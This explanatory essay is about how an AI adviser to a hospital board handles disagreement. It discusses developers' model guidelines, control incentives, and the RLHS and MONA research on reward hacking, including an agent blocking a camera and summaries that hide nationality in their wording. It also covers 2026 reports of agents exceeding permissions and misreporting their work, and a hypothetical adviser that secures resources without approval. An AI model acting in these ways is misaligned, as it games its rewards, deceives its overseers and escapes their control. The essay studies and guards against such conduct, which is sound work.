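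Other statements added to the pressure. Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told a Senate committee that the war would probably need more troops. On 1 October, answering questions after a speech in London, McChrystal rejected the kind of narrower strategy that Vice President Joe Biden favoured. Gates then said publicly that everyone in the review should advise the president "candidly but privately".

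According to Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010), McChrystal offered options of roughly 85,000 more troops, 40,000, or about 11,000 who would mostly train Afghan forces. He favoured 40,000. The military did not have 85,000 troops to spare, and 11,000 could not carry out the strategy he had proposed, so the list left little real choice. Biden and General James Cartwright, Mullen's deputy, worked on an alternative with about 20,000 more troops. Woodward reports that Mullen resisted presenting it until Obama insisted. In November Obama complained that he had really been given only one option.

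On 1 December Obama announced that he would send 30,000 troops, faster than the military had first proposed, and begin withdrawing them in July 2011. Before the announcement he put his terms in writing and asked his senior advisers in person whether they could support them. This was a sensible precaution, because officers who still wanted 40,000 troops and no withdrawal date would be carrying out the plan.

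Obama suspected that the military had tried to box him in. Gates, in his memoir *Duty* (2014), denied any such plan but recalled that he could not fully persuade Obama. A leak does not show that McChrystal or anyone above him intended it. Obama still changed the number of troops, the timetable and the aims. But he had to decide after the public had learned that his own commander expected failure without more troops, and this probably made the 20,000 option harder to choose.

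Opponents of the increase leaked too. In November the ambassador in Kabul, Karl Eikenberry, sent cables warning that President Hamid Karzai was not an adequate partner and that more American troops would delay the handover to Afghans. The cables soon leaked to the press. After the decision, Eikenberry told Congress that he supported it. His cables are a good model for recorded dissent because he gave his reasons and sent the cables before Obama decided, but the leak made them another source of public pressure.

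An AI adviser can avoid leaking its own advice, but it can't stop a member of staff from forwarding a memo. It can at least include the case for the board's other options in the same memo, which would make it harder for someone to use the memo to argue for only one side.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two leading AI developers have published texts that address much of this subject. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, from January 2026, sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026.

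The two companies want much the same thing in ordinary disagreements. Anthropic asks Claude to point out when a course of action seems mistaken, while respecting the final decision of those it works for, mainly users and operators (the businesses that build products with Claude). Claude may raise concerns in the conversation, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. It must not use deception or sabotage, or secretly do worse work.

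The new Model Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). GPT models should point out overlooked consequences and help people reflect, but should not treat a prediction of what someone might eventually decide as a decision already made. OpenAI also wants its models to strengthen people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves" (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). So GPT can tell the hospital's board that it may regret the merger, but must not plan the morning discharges on the assumption that the board will change its mind.

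In the previous edition, OpenAI (2025) was more specific about how long the model should argue. OpenAI told it to note briefly and respectfully that a request might conflict with the person's longer-term goals, and to respect the decision once the person understood the concern. Mowshowitz considers the two editions similar in philosophy and practice.

The companies differ more over when a model may refuse instructions. Lawfare emphasises that Claude can refuse instructions it judges sufficiently unethical, even from Anthropic, and quotes a comparison with a contractor who follows clients' wishes but will not break safety codes. OpenAI uses a chain of command in which its own fixed rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Under the 2025 edition, a model should follow developers and users except in specific categories where it must refuse or give only a safe, limited answer.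 Claude therefore has more room to refuse a plan on its own ethical judgement, while a board can more easily predict what GPT will refuse.

Neither approach gives an adviser much reason to refuse work on the merger. A longer wait is a bad result, but the hospital is entitled to make this kind of choice. The difference between the approaches would matter if the adviser expected the board's plan for closing the wards to kill patients.

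If Claude declines, it should do so openly. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes the passage that asks Claude to be a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude doesn't have to give its reasons, but it must not hand over weaker work while implying that this is its best. Anthropic adds that Claude should decline in order to stay out of the task, not to steer what happens, and that a refusal can be unsafe if Claude uses it as leverage. For example, Claude should not threaten to stop work on the hospital's rotas unless the board drops the merger.

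Both companies restrict manipulation. Anthropic tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. OpenAI pledges not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, and Mowshowitz reports that the new edition keeps this commitment unchanged. The 2025 edition also told the model not to steer users towards its own agenda, including by selective emphasis or leaving out viewpoints. An adviser could break that rule by giving the board only the figures that favour its plan, even if they are all accurate.

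For now, an overruled adviser should not go public. Anthropic accepts that an AI might in principle be justified in reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission, but thinks Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and that society has not prepared for it. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec barred the model from adopting whistleblowing as its own goal.

These texts describe intended behaviour. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*), and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. Anthropic's constitution is written for its general-access models, and the company says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A hospital or an army that buys a specialised planning system should therefore ask which rules that system follows.

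### Plans that other people carry out

Neither company seems to have written a rule for advice that depends on third parties. Both deal mainly with what the model does and with the choices of the people instructing it. When the board approves the merger with a staff of seven nurses, the surgeons and ward managers have to make it work, and the patients wait longer. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI wants its models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and the circumstances of the people affected, but this does not settle how hard an adviser should argue for the patients.

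It may also be unclear who has overruled the adviser. Suppose the finance director uses the adviser to prepare the board's papers and tells it to leave out the seven-hour forecast. The director is the user, but the board makes the decision. The adviser can object and refuse to write a misleading paper. If it sent the forecast to the board on its own initiative, it would be bypassing the person it works for.

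The hospital can solve this in advance by giving the adviser a channel for dissent. For example, the board could require every paper to include the adviser's own forecast in a box that the finance director can't edit. The US State Department has had a dissent channel since 1971, which lets diplomats send objections to the department's leaders without going through their own superiors. Anthropic allows Claude to use such a channel if someone with the authority to set one up has done so. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI, in its new section on human oversight, likewise asks GPT to flag disagreements with decisions, though it is unclear how far this extends beyond decisions about the model itself.

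### Whether an AI's refusal tells the board anything

An official who resigns gives up a salary, a career and influence, so other people can infer that the objection is serious, as they did when Fisher resigned in 1915. General Ronald Fogleman, the US Air Force's chief of staff, retired a year early in 1997 after losing confidence in the department's civilian leaders, but avoided a public protest. Kohn and others argue against resigning in protest. They say that a general who threatens to resign is bargaining with elected leaders, who may then prefer to appoint officers who never object.

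An AI system that refuses to help loses nothing comparable to what a human adviser might lose. The board may also be able to get the help it wanted by starting a new conversation or buying another model. But a refusal can be informative even when the adviser loses nothing by it. How informative it is depends on how much more often the adviser refuses bad plans than acceptable ones.

Suppose one plan in ten would do serious harm. The table uses invented rates to compare a finance director who rarely resigns with two AI systems.

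| Adviser | Resigns or refuses if the plan is seriously harmful | Resigns or refuses if it is not | Chance that a plan it rejects is seriously harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | 40% | 1% | 82% |
| AI that refuses readily | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| AI that refuses rarely | 60% | 2% | 77% |

The second AI system's refusal is almost as informative as the director's resignation, although the system loses nothing by refusing. The hospital can also estimate how often the system refuses good and bad plans by showing it a few hundred past plans with known results and counting the refusals, which nobody can do with a finance director. But these rates may change whenever the developer updates the model, and the system may already have information about how some of the old plans turned out.

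Refusing also takes help away from patients. Suppose the adviser's scheduling could cut the wait under the merger from 7 hours to 6.6. Refusing would then shorten the expected wait only if it had more than about a 27 percent chance of making the board switch to the morning discharges. Anthropic's rule against using refusal as leverage would forbid refusing for this reason even if the chance were higher. That seems right for an ordinary disagreement, because otherwise the adviser could overturn any of the board's decisions by threatening to stop work.

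The rule matters more because many organisations use the same model. If 1,000 hospitals each have a different human adviser who wrongly resists the board 5 percent of the time, about 50 boards face wrongful resistance. If they all use one model that has a 5 percent chance of a shared flaw, the expected number is still 50, but the flaw could affect all 1,000 at once. A health ministry that heard the same objection from 1,000 hospitals might also mistake it for 1,000 independent opinions. A model that kept campaigning after losing a vote could therefore have more political influence than a human adviser who did the same.

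### When to raise it again

One reason to repeat an objection is that the board may not have understood it. Suppose the board has an 80 percent chance of understanding the objection each time the adviser raises it, and a 25 percent chance of changing its mind once it understands. Switching plans would save an hour and a half per patient.

| Objection | Chance that it changes the decision | Average saving per patient |
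|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 18 minutes |
| Second | 4% | 3.6 minutes |
| Third | 0.8% | 0.7 minutes |

It may be worth raising an objection a second time, but hardly a third. Even the second would often be unnecessary if the adviser asked the chair to restate the forecast that the board is rejecting, to check that it was understood. If the board understood the objection the first time and gives way on the fifth without learning anything new, the adviser has worn it down. When people repeat themselves, their persistence shows that they care about the matter, because it takes time and uses up goodwill. An AI system's persistence doesn't show this in the same way, because it can raise the same point every morning with almost no effort.

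After that, the adviser should give one reminder before any step that is hard to reverse. For example, it could repeat its forecast shortly before the old wards close, while the board can still stop. Otherwise, it should return to the subject only if something has changed, such as the board gaining a new chair or two nurses dropping out.

There should be a limit on which new facts let an overruled adviser reopen a decision, because a system that watches enough data will always find some. If it tracks 20 independent indicators and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in any week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is 64 percent. The board and the adviser should therefore agree, at the time of the decision, on what result would reopen it.

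Suppose the board expects the merged unit to bring the wait down to six hours and the adviser expects seven. If four-week averages typically vary by about 0.3 hours around the true figure, a threshold of 6.5 hours would lead to the wrong conclusion about 5 percent of the time, whichever forecast is right. If the average is above 6.5 hours, the adviser can ask the board to reconsider without having to argue that the subject belongs on the agenda. If it is below, the adviser should drop its objection and tell the board that its own forecast was probably too high.

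## Keeping an AI adviser from taking over the execution

A developer can tell an AI adviser to accept a board's refusal and still train it in a way that rewards the opposite. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn high rewards. Suppose the hospital's adviser earns its reward from shorter waits. The length of the wait depends on both the adviser's plan and how well people carry it out, so the adviser can earn more by choosing a better plan or by influencing those people.

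With a 50 percent chance of full resources, plan A from the earlier example averages 30 points and the modest plan B averages 40. Suppose the adviser could raise that chance to 90 percent by advertising nursing posts and moving money between budgets without permission. Plan A would then average 86 points, more than twice the 40 expected from honestly advising B.

### Control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) draws such chains as diagrams. Arrows run from a system's decision to the things it affects, and from those to the system's utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. A system has an instrumental control incentive on some variable *X* if its decision can change its utility by changing *X*.

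The exact definition uses a thought experiment. Let the system follow its best policy, but give *X* the value it would have had under some other decision *d*, and change nothing else except what follows from *X*. Write *X_d* for that value. There is a control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy,

E[*U* with *X_d*] ≠ E[*U*]

where E[*U*] is the expected utility. In the hospital, *X* could be the surgeons' schedules. If the adviser's expected reward would change when the surgeons acted as they would have after a different memo, the adviser has a control incentive on their schedules.

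Everitt and colleagues prove that a control incentive on *X* is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through *X* to the utility. Flu seasons lengthen waits, but the adviser cannot cause or prevent them, so it has no control incentive on them. If a memo annoys the surgeons but they work as before, the adviser has no control incentive on their mood.

A control incentive does not imply a bad motive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes this incentive from intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy. An adviser may have the incentive and never learn to act on it. The incentive can also lead to useful influence, such as clearer instructions for the ward managers. The diagram does not show how strong the incentive is.

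One remedy is to make the adviser's reward independent of how its plan is carried out. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It may learn to change people's opinions so that they click more predictably. Their redesign rewards it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from each user's original preferences, so changing the user's opinions no longer increases its reward. The hospital could likewise reward its adviser using a fixed model of how well the hospital usually carries out plans.

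### What different rewards encourage

The table applies three kinds of reward to plans A and B, assuming that the board adopts whatever the adviser recommends, believes its forecasts and rates the advice by the result the board expects. The last column uses a simulated result, with the usual 50 percent chance of full resources.

| What the adviser does | Board's rating on the day | Average real result | Average simulated result |
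|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends B with an honest forecast | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Recommends A and promises full resources | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Recommends A with an honest forecast, then secures resources without permission | 30 | 86 | 30 |

Each reward favours a different kind of adviser. A rating given on the day the plan is presented favours an adviser that overpromises, because the board has not yet seen the results. It also favours one that panders, because boards tend to give higher ratings to plans they already like.

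Judging an adviser by realised outcomes penalises a false promise but rewards bypassing the board. It also cannot distinguish good influence from bad, because persuading the board to set the money aside could produce the same wait as moving the money behind its back.

Ratings informed by hindsight lie between the two. The rater sees the real or simulated results of the advice before judging it. In the table, these ratings favour honest advice to choose B, but only because the simulation ignores the adviser's interference. If raters saw the real waiting times and did not know how the adviser had secured the nurses, they would reward the interference too.

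A simulation based on past execution also has a drawback. If the adviser finds a legitimate way to win a firm commitment from the board, the simulation will give it no credit until someone updates the model.

### Training on simulated hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hindsight makes AI advisers more honest. Its chatbots advised customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. A customer might need an 8K television, for example, and have to choose among three models or buy nothing.

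A larger language model played the customers. It talked to the chatbot, made a choice and judged which of two conversations had served it better. It judged some chatbots straight after the conversation and others after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television met the requirement. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

Liang and colleagues scored the real value of each choice separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one. With immediate ratings, simulated customers grew more satisfied during training while the real value of their choices fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and real value rose together.

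They then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and these choices determined the regret rate.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
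| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users at first rated the two chatbots about equally, so a company that looked only at those ratings could not have told which one was misleading its customers. On average, users of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did worse than if they had bought nothing.

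The method works because the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot claims about the product. Even if the simulation contains errors, the chatbot cannot improve its reward by raising false hopes. But the outcome depends on what the customer buys, so the chatbot still has an incentive to influence that choice. This is usually harmless in a shop, where the purpose of advice is to influence the choice.

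A purchase is one decision by one person, and participants in the human study chose from prepared questions. A hospital merger would require simulating how the board, the surgeons and the nurses respond to each other over months. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage processes will need more adaptive simulations. The study provides strong evidence against rewarding advice by how it sounds, but much less evidence about an adviser that could interfere with the execution.

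### Rewarding foresight instead of results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, addresses that danger more directly. It studies reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and focuses on plans whose steps earn the reward only in combination.

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) rewards each step immediately, based on an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. Later results do not affect the reward for earlier steps. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

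In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system has an incentive to control every later stage of the task. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained with their method has an incentive to control only the current situation and the current reward. An adviser trained this way receives no later reward for having arranged for the nurses to arrive.

They compared the two forms of training on three tasks.

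| Task | What ordinary training led to | What their method led to |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but trivial tests that bad programs could pass | Better programs on separate tests |
| Summarise a loan application without nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that hid the nationality in their wording | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
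| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | Blocking the camera and pushing in two blocks | Pushing in one block |

The loan task also shows a weakness in fixed models of the executor, which is that an adviser can learn to steer such a model even though the model can't learn to cooperate. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen AI system make decisions from summaries written by a second system, which they trained with rewards based on how those decisions turned out. The second system learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen system's decisions came to depend on that signal.

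An adviser could do the same to a simulated hospital. If the simulation takes the adviser's memo as input, training may teach the adviser phrases that make the simulated board fund the plan. The hospital could instead give the simulation a plain list of what each plan needs, which would leave less room for such phrases. Liang and colleagues took a similar precaution by keeping the simulated outcome independent of the conversation.

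Farquhar and colleagues argue that for future systems with superhuman abilities, approval based on foresight will be safer than approval based on hindsight, and that other methods should deal with flattery and similar faults. In the hospital, the choice depends on the adviser's role. If it only writes one memo, the main danger is that it misleads the board, and hindsight helps with that. If it also sends instructions to staff for six months, it has many chances to set up a later result, so foresight is safer.

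Rewarding foresight has two weaknesses as a way to train an adviser. The adviser still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, so a board that rates memos on the day it receives them would again reward overpromising. The reviewers who give the reward should therefore know how well the hospital has carried out past plans and have the list of who has promised what. The method may also miss good plans that the reviewers do not understand. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to earn less reward than ordinary training and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

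Asking better forecasters for the approval can bring back the original problem. Suppose the hospital opened a prediction market on the waiting time. Traders who expected the adviser to obtain nurses without permission would forecast a short wait, and their forecast would raise the adviser's reward. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same risk in the loan task. Forecasters should instead predict how the plan would do if the adviser stayed within its permissions.

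### Work in 2026

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the task with the camera and the blocks. In the original researchers' released data, the system with ordinary training cheated in 91.5 percent of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7 percent. With perfect foresight approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent.

A real overseer will not have perfect foresight, so Heath replaced it with a model trained on examples to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. The best version again produced no cheating, but it did the intended task in only 11.9 percent of cases, so for now the result shows that a system can look safe because it has learned to do very little. Some of the shortfall probably comes from too little training, since that run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work.

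In *AdviSD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to advise other AI systems. It read the progress of a task and, before each step, could either send advice to the larger model doing the work, a version of Gemini or Claude, or stay silent. Its reward depended on how the task turned out, and after failures another program suggested how the advice could have been better.

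Some of those corrections would have changed nothing. In one example, an AI agent searches for flights reliably but guesses the passenger's identification number when booking. Advice to look up the number would prevent the failure, but more detailed advice on searching would not. Agrawal and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that learning from corrections that do not affect execution can limit how good the adviser becomes. A hospital adviser could also give advice that doesn't help, by responding to the surgeons' refusal with a longer analysis of patient flow.

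One training method estimates which pieces of advice mattered and learns mainly from corrections to those. In a test of software tool use, it scored 4.2 to 6.4 percentage points higher than training on outcomes alone. It also did better than training on an equal number of randomly chosen corrections.

The adviser could affect the result only by sending text to the system doing the work. This limits the behavior that outcome rewards can encourage, since the adviser cannot spend money or change a record itself. It could still learn to manipulate whoever reads the text, which matters more when the reader is a hospital board.

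### AI agents that exceeded their permissions

AI companies reported in 2026 that some agents exceeded their permissions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world effects were minimal.

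According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, most cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence. When Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. The cases described in detail arose during ordinary work such as searching the web and filling in forms. Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the instructions might have prevented some of them.

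OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for related reasons. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It sometimes went ahead without asking permission, at times using outside tools that might be unsafe, and it was not always honest about what it had or had not done.

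These reports show that an agent with access to tools may treat a missing permission as an obstacle to get around, even if it has no goal of its own. In separate incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that its models took misaligned actions while still working on their assigned exercises, and sometimes tried to stop the task. A hospital's agent could likewise advertise nursing posts without approval simply because the merger needs nurses.

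The reports are a good reason not to give an adviser tools it does not need for advising, but they do not show that a system which can only write memos would manipulate a board, or how often it would succeed. The closest evidence is from Anthropic's alignment researchers, who include steering a human coworker among the ways a model may act against a user's instructions. The reports also do not establish that outcome rewards caused the behaviour they describe, since unclear tasks may explain part of it.

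### Giving the adviser command

The opposite remedy is to let the adviser carry out its own plan, as Churchill did when he gave himself command in 1940. An AI system with a budget and the right to hire nurses could get the resources plan A needs, so A would be worth 100 points instead of 30. It could also correct the plan as soon as something went wrong, without waiting for the next board meeting.

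Letting an AI adviser carry out a plan itself makes most sense when it knows more about the work than anyone else, mistakes are easy to undo, and somebody else can check the results quickly. Rebooking patients' appointments may meet these conditions, but closing a ward does not. Closing a ward also depends on the surgeons' goodwill, which the system could not secure with any budget.

Giving the adviser command also removes a check on the plan itself. Suppose a sound plan gains 100 points and a flawed one loses 200, even with full resources. Suppose also that the board, when it decides, stops three quarters of the flawed plans but also a quarter of the sound ones.

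| Share of plans that are flawed | Adviser in command | Board decides |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 62.5 |
| 20% | 40 | 50 |

The adviser does better in command only if fewer than about one in seven of its plans is flawed. The hospital cannot know how many are flawed until it has a record of the adviser's plans, so it should hand over command later, if at all, and for one kind of task at a time.

An AI system that carries out a plan may also gain control over the evidence of whether the plan worked. In the task with the blocks, the agent that pushed them could also block the camera. A hospital system that ran both the new unit and its records could shorten the recorded wait by counting patients in corridors as admitted. Somebody outside the system's control should therefore measure the wait. A named manager should answer for the result, because the hospital cannot hold an AI system to account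 as it would a person, even though it can switch the system off.

### What the adviser may do before approval

Most advisers will need some access to the hospital's systems, if only to read bed counts and draft schedules. The hospital can sort an adviser's actions before the vote into preparing, requesting and starting.

| | Allowed before the board votes | Has to wait for approval |
|---|---|---|
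| Prepare | Draft the nurses' rota and the job advertisement in a private workspace | Putting either one into a live system |
| Request | Ask the surgeons which schedules they could work, and tell them that the board has not decided | Asking them to change their schedules |
| Start | Run a trial of the new timetable on copied data | Hiring, spending money, moving patients or closing beds |

Preparation can pressure the board if it comes as a surprise, as Bissell's proposed reserve of air crews might have pressured Kennedy. The adviser should therefore keep a list that the board can see of everything it has prepared and the cost.

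An AI adviser's requests can turn into campaigning. It can ask the surgeons about their schedules to inform the board's vote on the merger, but warning them that patients will suffer if the board votes no recruits them to one side. The adviser should send the board a copy of any message about a plan the board hasn't decided on. If it wants the surgeons to support the merger publicly, it should ask the board for permission to approach them.

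Before starting anything, the adviser should ask whether the hospital could fully undo the action and whether other people would rely on it in the meantime. The hospital can delete a job advertisement in a second, but a nurse may already have resigned from another hospital to apply.

Approval of a plan should not count as permission for every action that might help it. Each permission should name the action, the limit and the expiry date. Limits should apply to the total as well as to each step. If the adviser may spend up to £1,000 per order without asking, it could place ten orders of £900 and commit £9,000 without exceeding the limit.

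The hospital should enforce these limits through the adviser's account, which should not be able to publish advertisements or make payments until someone grants it permission. It should also use the system's logs as the record of what the adviser did, since an agent's own report may be wrong. When the account blocks an action, the adviser should stop, tell the responsible manager what it was trying to do and wait for an answer, even if it can see another way to do it.

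## Judging the advice once the results are in

Suppose the hospital merges its wards, and a year later patients wait as long as before. The merger may have been a bad idea, or the hospital may have carried out a good idea badly. The board needs to know which before it decides whether to try again and how much to trust the adviser next time.

*Purposeful Program Theory*, a book on evaluation, distinguishes theory failure, where a plan is carried out properly but doesn't work, from implementation failure, where it isn't carried out properly. Its example is a programme that gives people apples to improve their health. If their health doesn't improve, apples may do no good, people may not have eaten them, or the apples may have been unripe. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator has to work out what must happen between the delivery and the benefit, and measure each step.

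The theory behind the merger is that new nurses will free beds earlier in the day, so emergency patients will move upstairs sooner. If the nurses started work but beds came free no earlier, the theory was wrong at that step, but if the nurses never arrived, the hospital has not tested it. In *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity*, Carroll, Patterson and colleagues (2007) warn that nobody can tell these two kinds of failure apart without measuring how faithfully people carried out the programme.

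### "It was never properly implemented"

When a plan fails, the adviser can nearly always blame something that people left undone. Durlak and DuPre (2008), in *Implementation Matters*, reviewed research on more than 500 health, school and prevention programmes for young people. No study documented complete implementation by everyone involved, and few reported levels above 80 percent. But programmes often had good results at around 60 percent, so incomplete implementation does not by itself explain why a plan failed.

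How well a plan is carried out affects its results. In 45 of the 59 studies that Durlak and DuPre examined individually, better implementation was associated with better results on at least half of the outcomes. Some of this link may exist because well-run schools follow programmes more closely and would get better results anyway.

They also describe an analysis of 46 drug prevention programmes that had almost no effect on average. The analysts estimated what would have happened if staff had delivered the programmes consistently and intensively, and if the comparison groups had received no similar services. The estimated average effect rose from 0.02 to 0.24 on a standardised scale. The estimate may be right, but nobody ran the programmes it describes, and an adviser could make a similar calculation after almost any failure.

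A review of 72 studies of school programmes, described in Education Week (2021), weakens the excuse further. Programmes that schools followed moderately well tended to bring about as much benefit as those they followed closely. This might not hold for the merger, which does harm if it has only half its nurses. The adviser must therefore say beforehand which parts are essential, as it does when it sets execution conditions.

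The board can then ask whether the adviser wrote the conditions down before the decision, whether the hospital met them, and whether the plan produced the results the adviser forecast.

| What happened | What the board can conclude |
|---|---|
| The adviser wrote down no conditions, and the plan failed | The failure counts against the advice, whatever went wrong in the execution |
| The hospital met the conditions, and the plan failed | The failure is evidence against the plan |
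| The hospital missed the conditions, and the plan failed | The plan remains untested, but the board can check how likely the adviser thought this was |
| The hospital missed the conditions, and the plan worked anyway | The conditions were probably too strict |

### Scoring a forecast that has conditions

Suppose the adviser defines success as an average wait below five hours. It forecasts a 70 percent chance of success if the hospital meets the conditions and 15 percent if it does not, and it gives each case a 50 percent chance. Its overall forecast is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 15 = 42.5 percent. The hospital does not meet the conditions, and the merger fails.

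A standard way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which *Forecasting* (2020) traces to a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Chance of success | Brier score after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser's forecast for missed conditions, which applied | 15% | 0.15² = 0.0225 |
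| The adviser's overall forecast | 42.5% | 0.425² = 0.18 |
| A second adviser, who announced only the 70 percent | 70% | 0.70² = 0.49 |

The first score measures how well the adviser understood what would happen without the nurses. The overall score matters more for the board's original decision, because the board had to choose before it knew whether they would come. The board should also score the adviser's forecast of whether the conditions would be met. The adviser gave them a 50 percent chance, which scores 0.25, but a forecast of 90 percent would have scored 0.81. Without this score, an adviser could promise that the nurses would come and escape blame when they did not.

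One good score proves little about an adviser. An adviser who said that the merger had no chance without the nurses would have scored a perfect 0 here. Over many plans, however, honest forecasts score better on average. If each plan has a 15 percent chance of success, always forecasting 15 percent gives an average score of 0.1275, while always forecasting zero gives 0.15.

A single failure is also weak evidence against a plan. Suppose the board thought it equally likely that the merger's chance of success with full staffing was 70 percent or 30 percent. If the merger had failed with full staffing, the probability that the adviser's estimate of 70 percent was right would have fallen from 50 to 30 percent. Because the hospital did not meet the adviser's conditions, that probability stays at 50 percent.

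### The forecast that nobody can check

The 70 percent forecast therefore gets no score. An adviser could exploit this by making impressive forecasts that depend on conditions organisations seldom meet.

The board can find part of the problem by tracking how often the hospital meets the adviser's conditions. If the adviser gave each of 20 separate sets of conditions an even chance and the hospital met only two, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, at about one in 5,000. Either the adviser misjudges the hospital or it sets impractical conditions. But only those two plans would test the adviser's forecasts of how plans turn out when their conditions are met. If four out of ten such plans succeeded, the board would have fairly good reason to doubt a 70 percent forecast. At two tests in every 20 plans, it would need 100 plans to get ten tests.

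The problem is worse when the advice decides which plan the board tries. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that ordinary scoring then no longer guarantees honesty, because the decision-maker sees the result of only one option. Suppose one plan has a 50 percent chance of success and another has 10 percent, and the hospital rewards the adviser for a low Brier score on whichever plan the board picks. If the adviser is honest, the board picks the first plan and the adviser's score averages 0.25. If the adviser claims the first plan has only a 5 percent chance, the board picks the second and the score averages 0.09. The adviser gains by steering the board to the worse plan because its failure is easier to predict.

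*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several ways around this, including choosing partly at random so that every option has some chance. Suppose the board takes the plan with the better forecast 90 percent of the time and the other plan 10 percent of the time, and divides each score by the chance of choosing that plan. On average, both forecasts then count in full. The adviser scores 0.34 by being honest and 0.54 by lying, and since lower scores are better, it does better to tell the truth.

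The drawback is that the board sometimes takes the worse plan, which lowers the chance of success from 50 to 46 percent. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that the decision-maker can reduce this loss by giving the good options high probabilities. But the less likely an option is to be chosen, the more weight its single result carries, which makes the scores erratic, and no hospital would decide ward closures by lottery anyway.

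The board could, however, randomise smaller steps. If it draws lots to decide which wards start morning discharges first, the wards still waiting show roughly what would have happened without the change. For the merger, the board can look at hospitals that merged similar wards with full staffing. The adviser should name those hospitals before anyone knows the results, since it could otherwise pick the ones that make its forecast look accurate.

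Independent measurement matters here too, even if it covers only some cases. *Beyond Self-Resolution* proves that random audits reduce distortion in proportion to their frequency, so independently checking a random half of the cases halves the distortion. Raising the adviser's reward for good scores is no substitute, because if the measurement is distorted enough, a bigger reward only makes manipulation more profitable.

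### Throwing good money after bad

The board can also judge a plan while the hospital is carrying it out and can still stop. People often find this hard, and tend to keep investing in a failing course of action because of what they have already put into it. This tendency is called escalation of commitment.

Barry Staw's 1976 experiment is the classic demonstration of people escalating their commitment to a failing choice. Participants played a financial executive dividing $20 million in research money between a company's two divisions. Five years earlier in the story, one of the divisions had been given $10 million. Some participants had chosen that division themselves, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen it. Participants were most likely to put more money into that division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

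The finding on escalation of commitment is less secure than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists one mixed replication and one failed one, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

In 1987 Staw and Jerry Ross advised companies to have different people make the first and later decisions on a project. They also suggested telling a competent manager that a failed decision had been reasonable at the time, so that the manager would have less to lose by admitting failure. Finally, they suggested rewarding honest reporting as much as success.

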